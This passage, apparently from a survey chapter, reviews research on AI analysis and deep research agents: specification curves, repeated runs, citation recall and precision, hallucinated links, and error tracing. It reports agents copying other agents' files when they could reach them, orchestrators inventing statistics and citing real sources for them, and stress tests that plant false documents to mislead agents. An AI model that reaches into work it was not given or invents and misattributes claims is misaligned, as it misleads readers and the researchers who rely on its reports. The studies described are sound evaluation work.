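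Rewolinski and colleagues compared people and agents on the red-card question. Three data scientists read the 29 human reports and scored each from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). On average, 76% of the human reports scored above 50, compared with 86% of 100 Codex runs. The 76% is higher than the 20 out of 29 that found a statistically significant effect because the scores measure how affirmative the reports were. With so few human reports, chance could easily account for the ten-point difference between people and agents. The agents may also have known the published answer from training. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agents' scores clustered around 70 and 40.

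Much of the disagreement seems to come from choices that the question leaves open, rather than from careless work. Stock-market agents that chose the same method mostly got the same answer, which would be unlikely if carelessness caused most of the disagreement. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, even though the agents could depart from the method and had to fill in whatever the team had left unstated.

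The range of defensible answers is a property of the question, but the share of agents that give each answer depends heavily on the model and prompt. The 86% is therefore not the probability that referees are biased, and 34 votes out of 35 do not make share volume the right measure. More votes for a method do not narrow the range, though a better argument for it can. The boundaries of the range are also open to dispute, since the experts who reviewed reports for Miao and colleagues, including the immigration reports, often disagreed about which ones contained a major error.

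### Specification curves

One way to show the range is a specification curve. An analyst runs many defensible combinations of choices, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, and marks under each one the choices that produced it. Marlow's figures make a very small example:

| Shops counted | Change in sales per shop, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Those open at the start of each year | −5.8% |
| Average of the start and end of each year | 0.0% |
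| Only the 100 shops open throughout both years | +2.1% |
| Those open at the end of each year | +5.5% |

Every row in the table has equal weight, but the two extreme results come from the weakest methods. A count at the start of the year leaves out shops that opened later, even though the total includes their sales. A year-end count gives new shops too much weight. A specification curve is more useful when someone has judged the methods before seeing the results.

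Miao and colleagues built a much larger curve for the immigration question. They logged every model that agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral views fitted, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The central 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, which measures the uncertainty from a limited sample. The choice of analysis therefore added more uncertainty than the sample did. The measure of immigration had the largest influence on the estimates. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended strongly to give negative estimates, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones.

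The researchers also use the curve to judge single claims. Let $t_0$ be the result in a report, and $T$ the result of an analysis drawn at random from the curve. Their m-value is

$$m(t_0) = 2\min\{\Pr[T \le t_0],\; \Pr[T \ge t_0]\}.$$

A small m-value means that few alternative analyses gave a result so far from the middle in either direction. One human analysis in the immigration study found a negative effect more than 12 times its standard error, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result that low. The whole curve cost about $100 to produce and can be used to assess any number of claims about the same question.

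Gao and Xiao build their curves more systematically. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study, a second rejects the invalid ones before anyone sees an estimate, and a third writes a program that runs a set of the remaining combinations. Other agents check the work. Running this process on ten published studies cost between $28 and $96 per study. In one study, all 216 alternative analyses gave estimates with the same sign as the published result. In another, 95% did, but only 3% were still statistically significant once the agents calculated the uncertainty in a way that matched how the treatment had been assigned.

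A conclusion can hold up across many alternative analyses and still be wrong. In a third study, 91 of 192 analyses supported the published result, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment could have had one. The analyses shared a flaw, so their agreement was weak evidence for the result. An agent found the problem with a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none.

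### Repeating the run

A specification curve requires a record of the choices. Repeating the run is simpler, since a user only has to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. A few repeats can still mislead. If 86% of runs would return yes, there is a 64% chance that three runs will all return yes.

Rewolinski and colleagues add a comparison with data that contain no answer. They ran Codex 100 times on each of 11 datasets and another 100 times on a shuffled copy of each. Across the runs they made small changes that should not matter to a competent analyst, such as renaming columns or adding a leading statement to the question. A yes counted as well supported only if the average score was reliably above 50 and the scores on the real data overlapped little with those on the shuffled data. If $f$ and $g$ are the two distributions of scores, the overlap is

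$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\{f(x), g(x)\}\,dx,$$

which is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The researchers set the limit at 0.2.

Five of the 11 datasets met both conditions, although at least one run had produced a yes on every dataset. In one case, the comparison with shuffled data decided the result. Codex's average score was slightly higher on a question about schools (55.8) than on one about mortgages (53.5), but the overlap with the shuffled data was also greater for schools (0.28, compared with 0.10 for mortgages). Codex's scores on the schools question leaned towards yes partly for reasons unrelated to the data.

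For most datasets, five runs were enough to reach the same classification as the full set of runs. Three datasets, including the red-card data, needed far more. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was did not work as a substitute for repeated runs. A supervising agent's predictions of how often a repeated analysis would score higher were only weakly related to the actual results, especially on shuffled data.

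Repeated runs count as separate evidence only if the agents can't see one another's work. In early trials by Gao and Xiao, agents that could reach other agents' files copied them. In the main experiment, the researchers isolated the agents, then gave them written reviews from other AI agents. The spread of estimates stayed almost the same. When the researchers then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports, estimates based on the same kind of measure converged sharply, but mostly through imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

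### Choices that no agent makes

Specification curves and repeated runs can compare only the analyses that some agent thought of. All 150 stock-market agents estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend. In the human study that Gao and Xiao used as the model for their experiment, 58% of the teams used relative changes instead. The agents may have chosen a trend line partly because of their instructions, but a user who ran a thousand more of the same agents would probably still not have learned that most human teams took a different approach.

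Alizadeh and colleagues, however, found that Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as human teams did, and that Claude Code ran nearly three times as many specifications as Codex. But Codex almost never fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, while 70% of the Claude Code runs used one.

By the m-value, 13.5% of the human results in the immigration study fell among the most extreme 5% of analyses. Miao and colleagues take this excess as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and some of these may look extreme only for that reason.

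Omitting an analysis choice can also make a conclusion look more robust than it is. When Gao and Xiao repeated their assessments with an OpenAI model, the overall verdict matched the original for six of the ten studies. For one of the other four, the model never proposed controlling for a trend that predated the treatment. Without that control, 46% of the analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the original assessment.

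Researchers can miss some decisions when they record what agents did. Bertran and colleagues classified their agents' choices with a list of categories. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used no list and instead had language models read the code and reports of 204 of the red-card runs, along with 19 scripts by human teams, and group together the decisions that answered the same analytic question. Of the most common decision points it found, 60% had no counterpart in Bertran and colleagues' list, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses. About 7–9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, although in one comparison this estimate roughly doubled when a different model did the reading.

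This reading cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis, more than twice what Miao and colleagues paid for a run. The map was also somewhat unstable, since repeating the final grouping on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 decision points. Two complete rebuilds did agree on the common ones.

ForkSCOPE can recover choices that the original list missed, but not an approach that none of the analysts tried. Balaji and colleagues consider their 19 human scripts too few to show which decisions people favour and agents avoid. Finding an approach that all the agents overlooked therefore still requires analysts with different habits, such as people or models from another developer, who analyse the data without first seeing the agents' reports.

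## Tracing citation errors through three research systems

A deep research report often contains little computation that a checker could repeat. Most of its claims come from web pages, so the checker has to open the cited pages and see whether they support the text. If several agents worked on the report, the checker can find a bad citation this way but can't tell which agent introduced it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through three open-source research systems to find where the errors began.

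### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support, falls when a claim has no citation and when its citation doesn't support it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Let $C$ be the set of claims that need a citation, and $S_c$ the set of sources cited for claim $c$. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{number of claims } c \in C \text{ that } S_c \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } C},$$

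$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (c, s),\ s \in S_c, \text{ in which } s \text{ supports } c}{\text{number of pairs } (c, s),\ s \in S_c}.$$

Suppose a report makes ten claims that need a source. Eight have one link each, two have none, and six of the eight linked pages support their claims. Recall is 60% (six of ten claims) and precision is 75% (six of eight links). If the agent deletes the two bad links, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 60%. If it instead adds an irrelevant second link to each of the eight claims, recall stays at 60% but precision drops to 37.5%.

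Evaluations count supported claims in different ways. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each source separately, so a claim that depends on two pages together may get only partial support from each. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) calculates one support rate over claims that have a link and another over all claims. For the ten-claim report, these rates would be 75% and 60%, so a reader needs to know which claims a published figure includes.

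### References that do not exist

A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist or because the source doesn't support the claim. Software can detect many nonexistent sources by trying to open their links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) applies this test to ten commercial models and agents. It classes a link that fails to load as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has a copy, and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

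| System | Links | Failed to load (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Eight models with web search | 7,839 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents do worse than models that simply search, but their comparison reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general. The two agents they tested hallucinated 10.7% of their links overall. Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of all the links from the two agents, and OpenAI's hallucinated a smaller share than the eight search models did. The researchers also treat their hallucination rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page counts as hallucinated if the archive never saved it.

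Distinguishing stale links from hallucinated ones helps to identify the cause. About two-thirds of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once worked, which suggests that it found them through an outdated search index. Four of OpenAI's search models gave no stale links. All their dead links were missing from the archive, as we would expect if the models sometimes made up addresses instead of copying them from search results.

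The researchers then gave three models a tool that performs the same check and let them replace bad links before answering. On 435 questions, the share of links that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another breakdown in the paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as hallucinated after correction, so 0.6% may be too low. The tool could not classify a further 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

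An agent that replaces a dead link with a live one may still cite a page that doesn't contain the claim, which appears to be a more common problem than dead links. *DeepTRACE*, by Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the search engines and deep research systems it audited. IntuitionLabs describes another audit in which leading systems kept over 94% of links valid and over 80% of sources relevant, but accurately reported what those sources contained only 39–77% of the time.

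### Three systems with similar roles

Several agents may handle a claim before it reaches the reader. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that two well-known checks for hallucination, SelfCheckGPT and FActScore, examine only what an individual model writes. They don't follow an unsupported claim after another agent receives it as input.

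Hirsch and colleagues studied MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the top three open-source systems on the leaderboard of DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks. All three divide the work in roughly the same way. A searcher condenses web pages into excerpts or summaries. A researcher combines these into notes with citations. An orchestrator turns the notes into the final report, possibly without seeing the web pages. AI-Q also has a planner that writes an outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the report one chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it.

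### Testing one agent against its own inputs

The usual check of citation recall compares a sentence in the final report with the web pages it cites. Hirsch and colleagues instead compared each agent's output with the input that agent had received. They assumed the inputs were true and correctly cited, so an agent that repeated an earlier agent's mistake passed the test.

An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, tested one sentence at a time:

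1. The judge copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. The judge identifies the citations attached to each passage, and the program sets aside passages that have none. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. The judge looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
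4. The program keeps only passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence passes.

The program also checks that the copied passages appear word for word in the inputs, so the judge can't invent supporting evidence. These are examples of the four errors from AI-Q's runs:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food, with details that its inputs did not support. |
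| Uncited input reliance | The orchestrator explained how a trading model's attention reveals which data it focused on, relying on a researcher's note that gave no source for this. |
| Uncited output | The orchestrator reported Berkshire Hathaway's plan in 1992 to keep most of its major holdings, but dropped the note's link to the shareholder letter. |
| Insufficient citations | The researcher wrote that PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, citing a press release that gives only the first figure. |

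These errors differ in seriousness. The statement about Berkshire had a good source, which a reader could find in the orchestrator's inputs. A hallucinated statement has no such support, though it may still be true. Some details about the Japanese study do appear in the paper the orchestrator cited, so the model may have known the paper from training.

Slight overstatements could pass the test, because the judge is told to call a sentence fully supported when "most" of its information is supported. One way to reduce overstatement is to address it during writing. In one set-up, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) instructs the model to state the conditions under which a result holds, report disagreements between documents, and not combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion.

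### How often each agent erred

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each task. They discarded sentences that needed no citation. For excerpts copied from a page, they checked only whether the full page supported the excerpt, since an excerpt can mislead out of context.

| System | Agent | Model or service | Outputs with mistakes (%) |
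|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9 |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0 |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8 |
| AI-Q | Searcher: summary of several pages | Tavily | 62.0 |
| AI-Q | Searcher: excerpts from one page | Tavily | 3.8 |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8 |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6 |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6 |
| MS-Agent | Searcher: summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9 |
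| MS-Agent | Searcher: excerpts from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4 |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5 |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher: summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9 |

Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their outputs, far fewer than most of the other agents. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of MS-Agent's models, had the lowest error rate in the table, which suggests that the task matters a lot. But part of the advantage comes from the test, which automatically credits a summary of one page to that page, so the agent can't lose the citation or choose the wrong one.

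The researchers' scores are also hard to compare across systems. AI-Q's researcher attaches a citation to individual statements, and the judge checks each one. TrajectoryKit's researcher gives no citation markers, so the method counts all the pages the researcher found as sources for every sentence. This generous rule may explain some of the gap between 50.0% and 70.8%.

Hallucinations made up 79% of the AI-Q researcher's mistakes and 31% of its orchestrator's. Multiplying these shares by the overall error rates implies that about 56% of the researcher's sampled sentences and 10% of the orchestrator's contained hallucinations. In MS-Agent, hallucinations accounted for 92% of the researcher's mistakes and none of the orchestrator's.

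Orchestrators might hallucinate less because their inputs are already condensed, but in both systems the orchestrator also runs on a stronger model than the researcher. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and most of its mistakes at every stage were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues therefore think model capability is the more likely explanation. They acknowledge that a controlled test would have to run one system with the same model in every role and then change the model.

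### Where errors in the final report began

An agent's mistake matters to the reader only if it reaches the final report. To trace such mistakes, the researchers started with report sentences that their citations did not support, then checked whether the orchestrator's inputs supported each sentence. If they didn't, the researchers attributed the error to the orchestrator and stopped. Otherwise, they checked the supporting passage against the inputs of the agent that wrote it, and kept working backward this way until they found an error or reached a web page.

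| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final report (%) | 58.7 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator (%) | 84.7 | 52.6 | 100 |
| Errors traced to other agents (%) | 15.2 | 47.4 | 0 |
| Errors that were hallucinations (%) | 31 | 11 | 95 |

This method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of all final-report errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Recall was 58.7%, so about 41% of the claims that needed citations were not supported by them, and hallucinations affected roughly 13% of all claims that needed citations. Most of the other unsupported claims had some basis in the agents' material, but the report's citations did not point to it.

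MS-Agent's recall is low partly because of how it handles citations. Its agents cite internal notes by code, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace the codes with web addresses. It sometimes left them in the report, where they mean nothing to a reader, and the researchers counted those citations as missing. More seriously, TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality.

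The 84.7% figure probably overstates how many problems start with the orchestrator, because the trace works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. Suppose a researcher agent invents a figure of 40 franchised shops for Marlow and cites the 2025 annual report. The orchestrator repeats the figure but drops the citation. The trace records the missing citation as the orchestrator's error and never reaches the researcher's note. If a developer then made the orchestrator restore the citation, the report would wrongly attribute the invented figure to the annual report.

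MS-Agent's results are consistent with this. Its researcher agent made errors in 46.6% of sampled sentences, yet the method traced none of the final report's errors to it. Later agents may have left out the worst sentences, but their own mistakes may also have hidden the researcher's.

### How an invented claim acquires a real source

Three traces from AI-Q show how later agents can pass on an error without adding a new one. In one, the searcher summarised pages about a US Space Force office that coordinates activity between the Earth and the Moon. It added a claim, found in none of the pages, that the office would share tracking data with NASA and other users through joint databases. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the searcher's links. The orchestrator then wrote of "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" (SSA is space situational awareness, the tracking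 of objects in space) and cited three real articles.

Rewriting can also make a false claim harder to spot. In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud service, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. A reader could have tried the commands and found that they failed, but the orchestrator replaced them with a statement about "managed capabilities" that is too vague to test.

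In the last trace, the researcher attributed real figures to the wrong source. It wrote that infrastructure made up 6–7% of assets for large public pension investors and about 9% for public pension reserve funds. It had found these figures in other documents but cited only an OECD report that doesn't support them. The orchestrator copied the figures and the citation. It could have caught the misattribution only by opening the OECD report.

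### How reliable the method is

To test the judge, the researchers had two annotators label each of 50 sentences from AI-Q using the same categories, and a third settled disagreements. The method matched the final human label on 76% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the method and the people and 0.71 between the two annotators. The method therefore agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

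The 76% is based on only 50 sentences, so its margin of error is about 12 points. The method also chose the same supporting passages as the annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences. A trace through two agents is correct only if the results at both are correct, so a long trace is less reliable than a single test. No one labelled sentences from MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit, whose records and citations have different formats, so the results for those systems rest on less evidence.

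Another limitation is that the study used only 20 tasks. An agent may have supplied 200 sentences, but sentences from the same report share sources and often share mistakes, so they provide less information than 200 independent ones. All the tasks were in English, and the researchers excluded figures in tables, which are common in business reports. These problems are unlikely to explain large differences, such as 0.9% against 61.6%, but they might explain smaller ones.

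### Two small changes to AI-Q

Based on their findings, Hirsch and colleagues tried two remedies separately. The first added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt forbidding it to use information without a citation. The second replaced the researcher's notes in the orchestrator's input with the raw excerpts from the cited pages. This bypassed AI-Q's least reliable agent and used the system's most reliable output.

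| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Raw excerpts instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| No uncited information | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points on 50 tasks, with no clear effect on quality. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so these gains could be due to chance. The original recall of 64.5% differs from the earlier 58.7% only because this test used more tasks, which gives some idea of how much the choice of tasks matters.

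There is better evidence that the new instruction changed the orchestrator's behaviour. Uncited output fell from 48% of its errors to 13%. But the share for all citation mistakes fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share for other citation mistakes must have grown from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator seems to have often added an incomplete citation where it had given none before. The researcher's share of final-report errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, partly because the orchestrator's share fell. Some of the researcher's mistakes may also have become visible once the orchestrator's mistakes no longer hid them.

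### Writing from facts that keep their sources

A more thorough approach keeps each fact attached to its source throughout the writing. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) presents ClaimWriter, which extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to sections of an outline, and drafts each section from the facts and the links to their sources. For Marlow, one entry might read "2025 sales: £87.0 million", with a link to the annual report. ClaimWriter could rephrase the entry without having to trace the figure's source afterwards.

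Wu tested ClaimWriter with ClaimProbe, an audit that divides a report into claims and compares them with the evidence that the system retrieved. It measures hallucination, misattribution, the state of the citations and necessary-fact recall, which is the share of important facts that appear in the report. Without the recall measure, a system could score well by saying very little. ClaimProbe showed that strong research systems could omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their scores on general rubrics remained stable.

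Replacing only the final writer in three existing systems with ClaimWriter cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and raised necessary-fact recall by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall quality stayed largely the same. Since the rest of each system was unchanged, this supports the view that many errors and omissions arise during the final writing. These factors are relative, so a fourfold cut could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. Wu designed both the writer and the audit, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

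Source-linked facts also make a report easier to update. If Marlow restated its 2025 sales as £81.0 million, ClaimWriter could change that fact and revise the passages that use it. In Wu's comparison of update methods, ClaimWriter carried changed facts into the revised report at the highest rate and was also more cost-effective. But if the extractor misread the sales figure, the final report would repeat the error and cite a source for it. A correctly extracted figure can also be false if the source is wrong.

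### KPMG's report on AI

Citation errors can also reach readers in reports from well-known firms. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026), published by TechRadar, reported that a publication by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, warned that hallucinated citations were becoming more common. *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026), published by Engadget, said that KPMG had published the paper the year before and that an investigation had uncovered the problem.

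The finished text of the KPMG report doesn't show whether a research agent wrote it. An agent, a chatbot or a person could each have put in a false reference, and a person could also have copied one from somewhere else. A reader can check whether each reference exists and supports its sentence, but finding where an error began requires the drafts, notes and search results behind the report. Hirsch and colleagues could trace errors only because they had a record of what every agent received and wrote.

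## Reports that follow their sources and are still false

A report can have perfect citation recall and still be false. A cited page may be out of date, like Marlow's annual report after the restatement, or it may have been wrong from the start or have left out the fact that matters.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an omission of this kind in a research assistant for a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 produced output that began "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772, but the tool could return only 20 and its output did not mention the limit. If an agent then wrote that the archive has exactly 20 documents from 1920, its report would match its source but be false.

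Jeffries gave AI verifiers 46 false answers that agents had written from incomplete outputs. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted them:

| What the verifier saw | Asked "Is it supported?" (%) | Asked "Is it correct?" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output only | 96 | 98 |
| Tool output and the missing facts | 61 | 0 |

Asking the verifiers whether an answer was correct did not help on its own, because nothing in the output contradicted the answer. Giving them the missing facts helped only partly when they were still asked whether the answer was supported. They caught every error only when they had the missing facts and were asked about correctness. All 46 answers were false, so the test doesn't measure how often such a verifier would reject a true one.

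### One false document among the sources

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a source is credible but false. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a specific false conclusion and checked it against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed work. They placed documents supporting that conclusion among the sources an agent could retrieve. The documents contained no hidden instructions and stayed in an isolated test environment. One task asks how to simulate a catalyst in an electric field when its orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a chemistry program had a feature that solved the problem, but no such feature exists.

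The researchers tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. They also tested Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files while it searched the real web. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned or refuted it.

Without a false document, none of the open-source systems' reports reached the false conclusion. This shows that the systems did not invent these conclusions, but their reports could still have contained other false claims. With one false document, an average of 54.7% of reports reached the false conclusion. With two to five, the average was only slightly higher, at 58% to 61%. Repetition had a larger effect on Gemini, whose rate rose from 27% with one false document to 54% with three.

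A false document's apparent origin affected the reports more than its position in the search results, which made almost no difference. The open-source systems adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the document seemed to come from a prestigious institution and in 46.2% when it seemed to come from an obscure one. For Gemini, the figures were 54% and 8%. Documents that looked like research papers misled the open-source systems more often than social media posts did (61.0% against 37.5%), but they also contained more detail, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

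Timing had the largest effect. The share of reports that adopted the false documents' conclusion was 40.5% when those documents appeared in the first search results and 85.5% when they appeared just before the system wrote its report. The researchers suggest that further research gives an agent a chance to find something that challenges or displaces the false claim.

A system can also look resistant because it never saw the false document. The researchers separate the two possibilities:

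$$\text{adoption rate} = \text{share of tasks exposed} \times \text{adoption rate among exposed tasks}.$$

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. DeerFlow retrieved one in 94% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 80.9% of those, or 76% of all tasks. Most of WebThinker's 21-point advantage therefore came from retrieving false documents less often. With Qwen3.5-397B, both systems almost always retrieved one, and WebThinker's smaller advantage came from adopting its conclusion less often.

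### When the evidence against a page is available

An agent might believe a false page because it finds no evidence against the page. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions whose answers follow from ordinary business records. One asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record states the answer, but the agent can work it out by combining a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records, or from a second set of records that leads to the same supplier. In the misleading condition, the researchers keep all these records and add one article that names the wrong supplier.

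They ran five models in the same ReAct-style loop:

| Model | Accuracy without the false page (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The GPT-5.4 agent found at least one true record in all 100 runs with the false page. But it searched less, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and the share of runs in which it collected a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. Stopping early does not fully explain the false answers, since in two closely examined runs the agent gave the false answer after seeing a record that refuted it.

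GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it didn't have to search. Given all the records at once, it answered every question correctly without the false page and 91 of 100 with it.

This design makes the task harder for the agent, because only the false page states an answer outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a true report that also stated its answer outright, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% to 63%. The larger losses in the table probably overstate the risk for questions that good sources have already answered. They are more relevant to new analyses, where the correct conclusion may not yet be stated on any page.

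### Telling the agent to check

A simple safeguard is to tell the agent to be careful. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 64% and 67%, but the researchers wrote these knowing what kind of false page the agent would encounter.

Zhu and colleagues tried a general instruction too, which required primary or independent sources for any claim that affected the conclusion. They also tried a second agent that searched for evidence on the finished report's main claims, then corrected, qualified or removed the ones that failed. The ranges below cover DeerFlow's three models:

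| Safeguard | Reports adopting the false conclusion (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76 |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57 |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58 |
| Both | 15–62 |

Every safeguard helped every model, but none was enough. Combining the safeguards worked best for two models, but for Intern-S1-Pro it left 62% of reports misled, slightly more than either safeguard alone (57% and 58%).

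### How an early belief steers the search

A false belief can also determine what the agent looks for next. If the agent in the cavalry question had identified the wrong governor at step 1, it would have searched for that man's unit. Its report might then have cited accurate pages correctly, but those pages would have been about the wrong regiment.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for such chains in the trajectories of six deep research systems. They split each trajectory into single claims and actions, checked the claims against the pages the system had retrieved, and marked any action that relied on an earlier unsupported claim. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions, most chosen because they had caused other agents to hallucinate. Twenty-five of the questions have no answer, because the researchers changed a detail so that nothing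 could satisfy every condition.

| System | Invented claims (%) | Misattributed claims (%) | Actions built on earlier errors (%) | Right on 25 answerable questions (%) | Right on 25 unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 12 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 28 | 28 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 32 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | – | 24 | 8 |
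| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 80 |

The last two columns cover only questions with short answers. Gemini identified none of the unanswerable questions. Qwen and Salesforce identified many of them, but they also failed every answerable question, so their high scores may reflect a tendency to return no answer. A false premise in the user's question can mislead an agent much as a false page can.

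The researchers found that few actions built on earlier errors, but their measure misses errors caused by false pages. They checked claims against the retrieved pages, so a false claim copied accurately from a page counts as supported, and so do the searches that follow from it. Zhu and colleagues did see false claims persist in some WebThinker runs, where the system recalled a misleading document it had found early and reused it when writing the report.

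In the Gemini and OpenAI trajectories, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues take this as a reason to correct mistakes early. Some of this pattern would arise anyway, because an early error has more later steps to affect.

They also report two biases in how the systems used search results. The first, which they call the "Anchor Effect", is a preference for early results. The systems used far fewer passages from later searches, and tended to neglect later material even when it was more relevant. This seems to conflict with the finding that false documents did the most damage just before the report. An agent with a nearly finished answer may ignore late pages that would complicate it but still accept one that offers a ready-made conclusion. Neither study tested this explanation.

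The second, "Homogeneity Bias", is a preference for information that appears repeatedly. The researchers grouped similar passages and compared small groups with large ones of about the same relevance. The systems ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. If agents treat repetition as a sign of importance, a false claim copied across many sites would have an advantage over a correction that appears once.

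But the measure counts a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, which favours large groups. Suppose an agent uses each passage independently with probability 16% and has no preference for repetition. It will still ignore a group of one 84% of the time and a group of two only 71% of the time ($0.84^2 \approx 0.71$). The observed gap is no larger than that, so it is weak evidence of a bias towards repetition.

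### Experts who missed planted errors

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, needed a set of claims with reliable labels to measure how well AI checkers judge a report's claims against the wider literature. Experts usually provide these labels, so the team first tested how reliable the experts' labels were.

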